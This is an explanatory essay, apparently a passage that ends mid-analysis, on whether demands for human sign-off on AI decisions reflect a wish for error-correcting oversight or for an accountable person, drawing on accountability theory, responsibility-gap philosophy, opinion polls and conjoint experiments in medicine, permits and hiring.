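# When people demand human sign-off on AI decisions, do they want oversight or someone accountable?

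## Two reasons for wanting a human, and how to tell them apart

Human sign-off is a person's formal approval of a decision or action before it takes effect. Many people want it wherever artificial intelligence (AI) systems prepare decisions about loans, welfare benefits, medical treatment or weapons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require some form of human involvement in automated decisions. The arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", which means that a person takes part in each decision the system makes but doesn't specify what the person is there to do.

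Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a baker's loan application, and a clerk has to approve the refusal before the letter goes out. In one case, the clerk opens the file, sees that the system mistook the baker's monthly income for her annual income, and reverses the refusal. In another, the clerk has forty seconds for each file, cannot see the data behind the recommendation, and has never reversed one. The clerk's name is still on the letter. When the baker complains, the clerk has to explain the refusal to a manager, and perhaps to an ombudsman, and faces consequences if the explanation is bad.

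In both versions the bank can truthfully tell its customers that a human must sign. The first clerk provides oversight, which here means human review intended to catch and correct errors. The second provides, at best, accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain an outcome to others and bear consequences for it. The second clerk's work is only nominal review, in which a human formally approves but has too little time, knowledge or power to change the result. A reviewer with plenty of time and power can also end up approving errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

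A customer who wants "a human to approve it" could want oversight or accountability, and a bank would have to spend its money differently to provide each. Oversight requires trained reviewers with time to read each case and the power to overrule the decision. A bank may be able to provide accountability without any reviewers, as long as there is a record of who decided, somewhere to complain, and a penalty that somebody would feel.

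### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of an interdisciplinary seminar, describes human oversight as a control and safety layer around an AI system. Oversight is effective if it makes harms rarer and less severe, taking into account the risks that the human adds by intervening. For example, a clerk who reverses ten refusals, nine of which were sound, has made the bank's decisions worse.

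By this standard, a signature is little proof of oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop, without whom a decision cannot go ahead, from a human "on the loop", who watches a running system and can step in without touching every decision. They define oversight as the second role, and a person fills it only if they have the preparation and position to reduce the system's risks substantially. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who reviewed an AI system's chats with students, likewise says that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

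The distinction is partly a matter of wording. The first clerk at the bank signed and corrected in one step, and it would be odd to say this wasn't oversight just because the signature was compulsory. But the distinction matters in practice, because someone who only wants errors caught doesn't need a signature on every letter. Random checks, or an alarm that sends doubtful files to an expert, might catch more errors for the same money. And where an AI system's work is too good, too fast or too plentiful for humans to check directly, researchers look to other methods of supervision, known as scalable oversight.

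### What counts as accountability

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives a widely used account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the actor is the clerk or the bank, and the forum might be a manager, an ombudsman, a court or a journalist.

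Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information. He counts fines, ruined reputations and even having to explain oneself on television as sanctions. Answering to an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still qualifies as accountability, since parliament or a minister can act on the ombudsman's findings. Transparency alone does not qualify, because a bank that publishes its refusal rates gives potential critics useful material, but nobody at the bank has to answer their questions.

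On this account, accountability and human sign-off are only loosely connected. Bovens's actor can be an organisation, so a bank that hears complaints, gives reasons and pays for wrongful refusals is accountable even if no human sees the files. Accountability also comes after a decision, whereas sign-off comes before it takes effect. A signature can do little more than settle in advance who will have to explain the decision later. It makes nobody accountable if the baker never learns who signed, or if the clerk is allowed to reply that the computer decided and nothing further happens.

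The AI system itself is poorly suited to the role of actor. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who build AI, describes such systems as having no concept of punishment and being unable to learn from sanctions. The builders also didn't find it easy to name a human instead. One engineer thought it difficult "to point the finger at someone" when the systems are probabilistic.

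Bovens points out that accountability also works by prevention: a clerk who expects awkward questions may read the files more carefully. This will complicate the experiments, because a person can want somebody to answer for the outcome purely as a way of getting fewer errors. She would drop the demand if she learned that answerable clerks make as many mistakes as anonymous ones.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

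There are reasons for wanting a human besides catching errors and having someone accountable. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a lawmaker might want a human to fill. They say the list is illustrative and that one person often fills several roles at once.

The obvious reason for wanting a human is correction, which covers more than fixing factual mistakes. A doctor may know that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions, so a risk estimate that assumes transfusions is wrong for her even if it is right in general. A reviewer may also counter bias, such as when a facial recognition system misidentifies Black women more often than white men. Correction also includes the resilience role, in which a human limits harm when a system fails, as a pilot does by taking over from a failed autopilot.

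Their example of why correction matters is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer took part. That is a large difference, though the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed to begin with. Even with a reviewer, nearly half of the accusations were false, so having a human in the loop did not solve the problem.

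The accountability role puts a human in the loop so that someone is legally liable or morally responsible. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, like a physician who uses software that only offers information. A person without these is a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame. Elish's better-known term, "moral crumple zone", is similar and describes a human who is blamed for a system they hardly controlled. The second bank clerk is a liability sponge but still fits Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well, since the clerk gives an explanation, answers questions and faces consequences, which shows that an arrangement can make someone accountable and still be very unfair to them.

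A human in the justificatory role supplies reasons, which is the first stage of the accountability relationship Bovens describes. The process goes no further if nobody can question the reasons and nothing depends on them. Crootof and colleagues add that a human who does not understand the system can only offer a rationalisation after the fact.

The other five roles serve neither wish directly:

- **Dignity.** Some people hold that a machine which makes a serious decision about a person treats her as an object. On the strong version of this view the mere presence of a human helps. On the weaker version it helps only because a human can listen, take account of circumstances or let her contest the result.
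- **Friction.** Humans are slow, and slowness can be useful. A rule that a person must approve each trade would rein in high-frequency trading even if the person never refused one.
- **Jobs.** The "warm body" role keeps people in work, whatever they contribute to the decision.
- **Standing in.** The human is there as proof that somebody has done something about the risks. *Humanwashing* (2026) complains of this use: developers offer a "human in the loop" as an assurance while few people examine what the oversight amounts to.
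- **Interface.** A doctor delivers the news that an algorithm produced, because patients would rather hear it from a doctor.

The list helps separate motives because its roles require different amounts of power. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify the result needs insight into how the machine reached it, but no power to change it. A liability sponge need only be present. So a rule that demands a signature from a person who cannot overturn the decision cannot achieve correction, whatever its drafters intended.

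The reasons people give are weaker evidence. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals with jobs to protect tend to argue that only they can catch the errors. Ordinary survey respondents have less at stake, but they too may say "it could make a mistake" because that reason comes to mind most easily.

### The worry that nobody is to blame

People may insist that a human answer for a decision, even when the bank could, partly because of a worry that philosophers call the responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, and whoever runs it as described takes on the responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer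 is at fault.

This division doesn't work well for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing unusual, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after months of adjusting itself. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, yet it seems that somebody should be held responsible.

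Matthias mentions human sign-off only in a footnote, about a system that diagnoses lung cancer. He writes that the "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this because the system was meant for places with no expert, and nobody would need it if every machine could have one. The footnote gives both tasks to the same person, but they can be separated. An expert can check a diagnosis while the hospital takes responsibility for it, or a hospital manager can take responsibility without anyone checking it.

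The philosopher John Danaher raises a narrower worry in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which is that people will want to punish someone for harm caused by robots when there is no one it is right to punish. When an agent causes harm, he argues, people look for someone who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm, and people will want to blame the robots or the firms and programmers behind them. But robots lack the mental capacities that make blame fitting. If a robot learned to do something its programmers could not have expected, they neither intended the harm nor recklessly risked it, and any remaining blame is spread thinly over a large team.

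Danaher separates the question of who deserves punishment from the question of who pays. Lawmakers can make a company pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund. In the loan case, the bank can compensate the baker whether or not a clerk ever saw her file. But these arrangements do not make anyone deserve punishment. Danaher considers holding the heads of robot companies responsible as military commanders are for their troops, and recalls the execution of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, allegedly without his knowledge. The same objection applies to junior employees. A bank can announce that whoever signs takes the blame, which gives angry customers a target, but the announcement does not make the clerk guilty of anything.

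A strict believer in deserved punishment might say that there is no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher concedes this but worries about what people may do when their wish to punish goes unsatisfied, such as finding scapegoats or losing trust in the law.

There is a little experimental evidence that people are punished less for a bad result when they delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had people solve ten logic puzzles and then choose whether their own performance or a delegate's would determine another player's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the human participants. The affected player could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had made the choice. Players treated people who had delegated to the algorithm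 significantly better after bad results, but the type of delegate made no difference after good ones. This is consistent with a retribution gap, but players may also have thought the delegator had less control over a machine's failure, and so felt less need to punish. The experiment measured only what players did, so it could not show whether they wanted more punishment than they gave.

Not every philosopher accepts that these gaps exist. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and the amount anyone can bear under the leading theories. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be morally responsible for it. Some sceptics argue that apparent gaps close once we separate answerability, which means owing an explanation or an apology, from accountability,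 which means being open to blame. (Bovens's use of "accountability" covers much of both.) Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that whoever sets the terms on which an AI agent works owes an answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand, and that this closes the responsibility gap. That seems right for explanations, and it doesn't require a human to approve each action, but it doesn't address the wish to punish that Danaher describes.

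### What each wish predicts

If people want a human to catch errors, they should value human sign-off more when the AI errs more often, and not at all when the human doesn't improve accuracy. If they want someone accountable, they should still value sign-off from a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy, but stop valuing it when someone else is credibly accountable for the outcome.

| What changes | If people want errors caught | If people want someone accountable |
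|---|---|---|
| The system makes more errors | Human sign-off becomes more valuable | Little change, or a modest rise |
| The reviewer adds no accuracy | It loses its value | It keeps its value |
| Somebody else credibly answers for the outcome | No change | It loses much of its value |

The error rate is the weakest of these tests, because more errors also give people more reason to want someone accountable. A useless reviewer makes a better test, provided that people believe the reviewer is useless. Many people who are told that a clerk has never improved on the system's decisions will still assume that a human would catch an absurd one. If, as seems likely, most people want some oversight and some accountability, the results will fall between the two columns.

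A harder problem is that other wishes can produce the pattern in the right-hand column. Someone who finds it degrading to have a machine decide about her will want a human even if the human adds no accuracy. So will someone who wants to be heard. The baker, for example, may want to tell her story to a person whether or not it changes the outcome. People may also want a clerk who can bend the rules for a deserving case, and if the researchers score accuracy by the rules, they will count every such exception as an error. People with any of these three wishes would still value a reviewer who doesn't improve measured accuracy, even if they didn't care about accountability.

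The last row of the table helps here, since the bank director's promise to answer for refusals should not weaken a wish for dignity. But it helps only if respondents read nothing else into the promise. They may imagine a meeting where the baker can put her case, which would also satisfy the wish to be heard. A clean test would have to offer the baker a hearing in both conditions or in neither.

Most of the evidence on what people want comes from two kinds of study. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random. A respondent might see two banks that differ in their error rates, in whether a clerk approves each refusal, and in who answers for mistakes. From thousands of these choices, researchers can work out how much people value clerk approval, and whether they value it more when the error rate is high. In a vignette experiment, people judge short stories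 that differ in one or a few details. Half the participants might read that the clerk could have reversed the refusal, and the other half that she could not.

Both methods use imaginary cases, with no real loan at stake. They can distinguish two preferences only if the researchers vary the relevant features separately. If the only feature offered is "a human reviews and takes responsibility for each decision", respondents who want the first clerk and respondents who want the second will both choose it, and no analysis of their choices can distinguish the two groups.

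## Surveys that weigh a responsible human against accuracy

### What opinion polls can show

Most poll respondents want humans to stay in charge of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten US adults think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with a health care provider who relied on AI to diagnose and treat them (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34 percent of respondents would let AI assist with hiring decisions but not make the final call, and 26 percent would let it assist with parole decisions.

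A respondent could give any of these answers because they want oversight or because they want someone accountable, and the pollster would record the same answer either way.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, gave people more options to choose from. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents considered seven decisions, including loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners, and picked the best way to make each one. Averaged over the seven decisions, they answered as follows:

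| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

By 2023, 92 percent of the answers gave a human some role in the decision. Demand for human control rose significantly in five of the seven scenarios, including loans. Baumann and colleagues link the change to the boom in generative AI, though two surveys 17 months apart can't rule out other causes.

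The second option in the table is close to a definition of oversight, and it lost support, while the option of not using AI at all gained it. This counts slightly against the view that people only want errors caught, because a human working alone has no machine to catch their mistakes. But someone who had come to think that AI is usually wrong, or that reviewers approve everything, would also have moved toward the option without AI. None of the options mentioned who would answer for a bad decision, so people who cared about that had to guess.

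A Canadian poll on banking comes close to asking people why they want human sign-off. In the University of Georgia's *Canadians trust AI for everyday banking, not big decisions*, the leading worries about AI were inaccurate information (61 percent), privacy and security risks (55 percent) and lack of accountability (54 percent). Errors and accountability worried similar shares of people, and many must have named several worries, since the percentages total far more than 100. However, these are reasons for distrusting AI, and someone who worries about inaccurate information doesn't necessarily think that a bank clerk would spot it.

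Poll respondents can also ask for a human without giving anything up. In a national poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), only 42 percent were open to AI in their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. Yet 51 percent had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. To learn how much people want a human, researchers have to make them give something up for one, as conjoint experiments do.

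### Danes who wanted the physician to be responsible

The most striking conjoint result in favour of accountability comes from Denmark. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) used two small focus groups to identify six features of medical AI that seemed to matter to people. They then surveyed 1,027 Danish adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each respondent made 12 choices, each time picking one of three hypothetical AI systems for a hospital or "None of these".

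The researchers used these choices to estimate a score, called a part-worth utility, for each version of each feature. A higher score means the version makes a system more attractive. The gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores determines its weight.

| Feature | Most attractive version | Least attractive version | Gap in score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible for the decision | System responsible for the decision | 3.80 | 46.8% |
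| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision | No explanation available | 1.94 | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias | Not tested for bias | 1.20 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician's decision | As good as a physician's decision | 0.59 | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis | Treatment planning | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Severity | Less severe disease only | Less severe and very severe disease | 0.12 | 1.5% |

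The Danish respondents appeared to care seven times as much about having a responsible physician as about how well the system performs. If that were right, catching errors would probably not be the main reason people want human sign-off.

The problem is in the performance row, where even the worst system on offer was as good as a physician. Ploug and colleagues set this minimum because they assumed no hospital would introduce anything worse, and they concede that a lower one would probably have changed the weight. Respondents were therefore choosing between a responsible physician and an improvement on the existing standard of care, and never had to give up an acceptable error rate to keep a physician responsible. They already trusted that standard, with nearly nine in ten reporting some or a lot of trust in physicians.

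A feature's weight is its gap divided by the sum of all the gaps. The gaps in the table add up to 7.90, and 3.80 divided by 7.90 is 48 percent, close to the published figure for responsibility. (The small difference is probably because the software calculates each person's weights and then averages them.) Suppose the survey had also included a system much worse than a physician, and people disliked it enough to widen the performance gap to 3.80. The sum would rise to 11.11, and responsibility and performance would each get 34 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind about physicians.

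The responsibility row has a different problem, which is that "responsible for the decision" can mean either that the physician answers for the decision or that the physician makes it. A respondent who took it the second way may have wanted a trained person to look at the scan and overrule the machine, which is oversight. The alternative, "system responsible", is just as unclear, since a respondent could have taken it to mean that nobody answers for mistakes or that no human is involved. The survey also had no version in which the hospital was responsible. Even if every respondent took "responsible" to mean answerable, the result would show that people prefer an answerable physician to an answerable machine, but not whether an answerable organisation would do as well.

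Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the Danish survey with 596 people in Singapore. They defined responsibility more clearly, as who "ultimately bears responsibility" for the system's suggestions. Responsibility again came first, but with 31.5 percent of the weight instead of 46.8. Explainability followed with 27.7 percent, and quality got about 9 percent. Quality again started at "as good as a doctor's", so the survey has the same main weakness as the Danish one. The clearer wording may have lowered the weight on responsibility, but the country, the year and the panel had changed too. Severity of disease, which hardly mattered to the Danes, got about 11 percent in Singapore, and that alone would push the other weights down.

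Researchers also move between the two meanings. Toh and colleagues asked who bears responsibility and concluded that AI suggestions should be subject to doctors' oversight. In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (2023), Holm and Ploug asked 643 Danes how strongly they agreed that it was important that "a human being is responsible for the decision". They concluded that people want a human to make the final decision. If specialists do this within a single paper, respondents with a few seconds for each screen probably do too.

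Holm and Ploug's survey is still useful, because it went beyond medicine. Respondents rated five features of an AI system in eight settings, on a scale from 1 ("completely agree" that the feature is important) to 5 ("completely disagree"). These are four of the settings:

| Setting | A human is responsible | The system performs at least as well as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 1.36 | 1.57 |
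| Ambulance dispatch | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Consumer loan | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Parking ticket | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The large Danish preference for responsibility over performance disappears here. Across all eight settings, the average scores were 1.65 and 1.70. As in the conjoint survey, the minimum performance was a system as good as a human, but here people judged whether reaching that minimum mattered, not how much they would give up to exceed it. Respondents could rate everything as important, and mostly did, so the ratings don't show what they would give up. They do suggest that a responsible human matters more in a hospital than in a car park. That fits a wish for either oversight or accountability, because a wrong diagnosis is a more serious error than a mistake in a car park and gives people more reason to hold someone to account.

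### Americans who could choose a bad machine

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in which the AI could be worse than a doctor. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth photographs the rash and an AI makes an initial diagnosis. Each respondent chose between two such visits six times. The visits varied in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved the AI.

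They measured each feature's average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people choose a visit when that feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. A clinician's presence raised the probability by 0.184. An AI better than a specialist raised it by 0.325, compared with one worse than a general practitioner.

Bracic and colleagues report these effects as percentages, saying people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, and the university's news story, Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, does the same. But the unit is percentage points. When people must pick one of two visits, the average visit wins half the time, so an effect of 0.184 means that visits with a clinician won about 59 percent of the time and visits without one about 41 percent. An 18.4 percent increase would have raised 41 percent only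 to 48. By the same reasoning, visits with the worst AI won about 31 percent of the time and visits with the best about 63 percent.

Performance had a larger effect than the human here. Moving from an AI worse than a general practitioner to one about as good added 19.1 points, nearly three-fifths of the performance effect, but the Danish survey left out this step. Moving from there to the level of a specialist added 5.7 points, and moving beyond the specialist added another 7.7. Together, these improvements above the level of a general practitioner were worth 13.4 points, less than the clinician's 18.4.

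That makes the American and Danish results much easier to reconcile. People in both countries seem to care a lot that an AI system is at least as good as an ordinary doctor, and less about how much better it is.

Bracic and colleagues described the clinician in this experiment only as "present during the visit". They meant this to represent a human in the loop, but they didn't tell respondents that the clinician would check the diagnosis, could change it, or would answer for it. Some respondents may have pictured a doctor looking at the rash, and others may have wanted company. When asked to explain their first choice, 25.7 percent mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7 percent mentioned the clinician. But we can't tell from an answer like "there was a clinician" what the respondent wanted the clinician to do.

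Someone who wants errors caught should value a clinician most when the AI is worse than a general practitioner. Bracic and colleagues report only the average effect across good and bad systems, so their results can't show whether respondents did. FDA approval, which checks the system rather than each diagnosis, was worth 11.1 points, as was certification by the Mayo Clinic. Respondents therefore put some value on checks that involve no human at the visit, though again they may have seen approval as giving them somebody to complain to.

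Greater accuracy doesn't persuade everyone to choose an AI over a human doctor. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, offered Americans a choice between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and 52.9 percent chose the doctor. Telling some respondents that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, enough to raise an even chance to 60 percent. A promise that clinic staff would listen carefully to the patient in a 45-minute interview also multiplied the odds, by 1.27. So some of what people want from a human doctor may be to be listened to, apart from any wish for someone to catch errors or be accountable.

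### Permits, where humans counted for little

Outside medicine, the human can matter far less. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked a British online panel to choose between systems for processing permits. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits that officials had little discretion to grant or refuse, and the other half considered parking permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had a lot of discretion. The effects, in percentage points, were as follows:

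| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | – | – |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

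Only the visa result is solid evidence that people wanted a larger human share. In the parking scenario with much discretion, respondents slightly preferred to stop at 25 percent. Perhaps they thought an algorithm was less likely than an official to favour some carers over others.

In the appeal row, removing the right to appeal reduced support for a visa system by more than twice as much as a large human share raised it, and the difference was greater for parking. An appeal comes after the decision and gives the applicant a forum where someone has to defend the result, which is close to what Bovens means by accountability. Appeals also correct errors, so this result can't show whether people want oversight or someone accountable. But it does suggest that people who demand human involvement might accept less of it if they can appeal when the system gets it wrong.

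Horvath and colleagues also tested whether a larger human share would make up for a less accurate algorithm, as it should if people want errors caught. In the visa scenario, the large human share was worth about 2 points less when the algorithm was 99 percent accurate than when it was 80 percent accurate. This difference is in the predicted direction, but its standard error was also about 2 points, so it could easily be chance. The parking scenarios showed no difference in the predicted direction. An experiment with job-seekers tests the same prediction for hiring.

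This is weak evidence against error-catching. Human involvement had an effect of only 4 points on visas, and the experiment wasn't precise enough to detect whether a better algorithm cut that in half. The wording may also have hidden such a change. Respondents saw systems with, for example, "25% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", which is a strange way to divide a decision and doesn't suggest that anyone is checking anything. The sample screen for visas gives accuracy as "99% of decisions are correct". Respondents who took that to cover the official and the algorithm together would have had no reason to think that a larger human share prevented errors, since the figure already included the official's contribution.

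### Why the rankings disagree

Put side by side, the four conjoint experiments look like this:

| Experiment | What varied about the human | What varied about accuracy | Which counted for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploug and colleagues | Physician or system responsible | As good as a physician, up to significantly better | Human |
| Toh and colleagues | Doctor or AI system responsible | As good as a doctor, up to much better | Human |
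| Bracic and colleagues | Clinician present or absent | Worse than a general practitioner, up to better than a specialist | Accuracy |
| Horvath and colleagues | Human share of the decision, from none to 75% | 80% to 99% correct | Accuracy |

Respondents valued human involvement above accuracy whenever the AI was at least as good as a doctor, and below accuracy whenever it could be clearly bad. This suggests that the ranking depends on the range of accuracy, but it could also depend on wording. The surveys where human involvement ranked higher all used the word "responsible", and the others used something weaker. Because accuracy and wording changed together across the four experiments, we can't tell which mattered more. The settings also differed, since respondents to the medical surveys were imagining themselves as patients, whereas a visa applicant is usually somebody else.

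Ploug's 46.8 percent and Bracic's 18.4 points measure different things, so comparing them can't show that Danes care more about human involvement than Americans do. The Danish figure is a share of a total, which depends on which features the researchers included and how far apart they set the extremes. Adding a seventh feature, such as price, would lower that share. The American figure is a change in the probability that an option is chosen over one rival. It would stay roughly the same if the researchers added a worse AI to the survey, unless people's wish for a clinician depends on how good the AI is.

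One can fairly compare how much respondents valued particular changes within the same experiment. The Americans valued having a clinician present about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equally good. British respondents considering visas valued a 75 percent human share half as much as raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. These comparisons apply only to the changes respondents saw, but they are more informative than a claim that people rank accuracy above humans or the reverse.

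The results of different experiments can be compared, with some caution, when the improvements in accuracy are similar. Ploug's and Bracic's experiments both offered improvements from about the level of a doctor to well above it. The Danes valued a responsible physician about six and a half times as much as that improvement, and the Americans valued a clinician's presence about 1.4 times as much. Over similar ranges, then, respondents in both countries valued the human more than the added accuracy, but by very different margins.

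Some of that difference may be technical, since one ratio uses part-worth scores and the other uses probabilities, and some may reflect differences between the countries. But the wording could easily account for a lot of it. Danes who rejected "system responsible" were turning down a hospital where, as far as they could tell, no person would answer for a mistake, while Americans who chose a visit without a clinician could still assume that the clinic would be liable.

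## A hiring experiment that varied how often the system was wrong

The British permit experiment was too imprecise to show whether people value a human less when the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with a larger experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They recruited 1,919 American job seekers. The choices were hypothetical, but three in four participants said an AI system had evaluated them before.

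### One of the eight choices

Each job seeker chose eight times between two hiring systems, picking the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. This is one of the choices, slightly reworded:

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process | The AI decides | A human decides, after suggestions from the AI |
| Share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
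| Explanation of the decision | None | A meaningful one |
| Applicant can ask for a human from the start | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant can ask a human to look again after a rejection | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit for bias | No | No |

Somebody who picks System B accepts three times as many wrongful rejections in return for a human decision and an explanation. One such choice can't show which of the two they wanted, but the 15,352 choices together can, because every feature varied at random and independently of the others.

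In a third version of the decision process, the AI screens applicants first and a human decides among those who pass. The error rate could also be 20 percent. Wang and colleagues use "opt-out" for the right to ask for a human from the start, which lets an applicant avoid the automated evaluation, and "appeal" for the second look after a rejection.

Most respondents were paying attention to accuracy. When Wang and colleagues asked afterwards, 92 percent correctly said that the error rate had varied from one choice to the next.

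### What the job seekers valued

Wang and colleagues report average marginal component effects, the measure that Bracic and colleagues used for clinic visits. Systems in which the AI decided alone won 32.0 percent of their comparisons, compared with 60.4 percent for systems in which the AI suggested and a human decided. Features other than the decision process were randomized, so they were about equally common in both groups and cannot explain the 28.4-point gap. The published effect is 28.7 points because it comes from a regression that also adjusts for small chance imbalances. Averaging over both versions with a human lowers the effect to 27.2 points.

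| Change in the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI suggestions or after AI screening | +27.2 |
| Appeal becomes available | +15.6 |
| Opt-out becomes available | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

The first two effects, accuracy and human involvement, are too close to tell apart statistically. Accuracy could be plainly bad in this experiment, so the result fits the earlier suspicion that human involvement mattered far more than accuracy in the Danish survey in large part because the survey covered a narrow range of accuracy.

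The same average effect can come from a minority with strong feelings or a majority with weak ones. Here, 77 percent of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, though eight choices are too few to classify any one person reliably.

These effect sizes fit poorly with the view that people want a human only to catch errors. Cutting errors by 20 percentage points raised a system's appeal by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points per percentage point. At that rate, a flawless human should add about 14 points to the appeal of a system that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. Respondents valued a human in such a system at 28.5 points, about twice what perfect correction would seem to justify. Wang and colleagues warn against treating comparisons of this kind as exact exchange rates, and nobody tested error rates below 10 percent, where each remaining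 mistake might matter more.

### Whether an appeal is worth more when the system is worse

The main test is how these values change when the system is wrong more often. This test is clearest for appeals, because a qualified applicant whom the system wrongly rejected can get a second look from a human, who could correct the mistake.

Suppose respondents expected appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Appeals would then cut the error rate from 10 to 5 percent in the most accurate systems, worth about 7 points at the rate above, and from 30 to 15 percent in the least accurate, worth about 21 points. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should therefore value them about 14 points more in the least accurate systems than in the most accurate.

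It rose by 0.1 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. The interaction was not statistically significant, but that alone proves little, because an imprecise experiment, like the one on permits, can fail to detect even a large interaction.

An equivalence test deals with this by presuming that a change is large enough to matter unless the data rule that out. The researchers decide beforehand on the largest change they would regard as negligible. Wang and colleagues registered a bound of 5 percentage points in either direction before they looked at their data. They ran two one-sided tests, one against a rise and one against a fall of 5 points or more, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. A feature passes both tests exactly when its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

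| Feature | Change in value as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human decides | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

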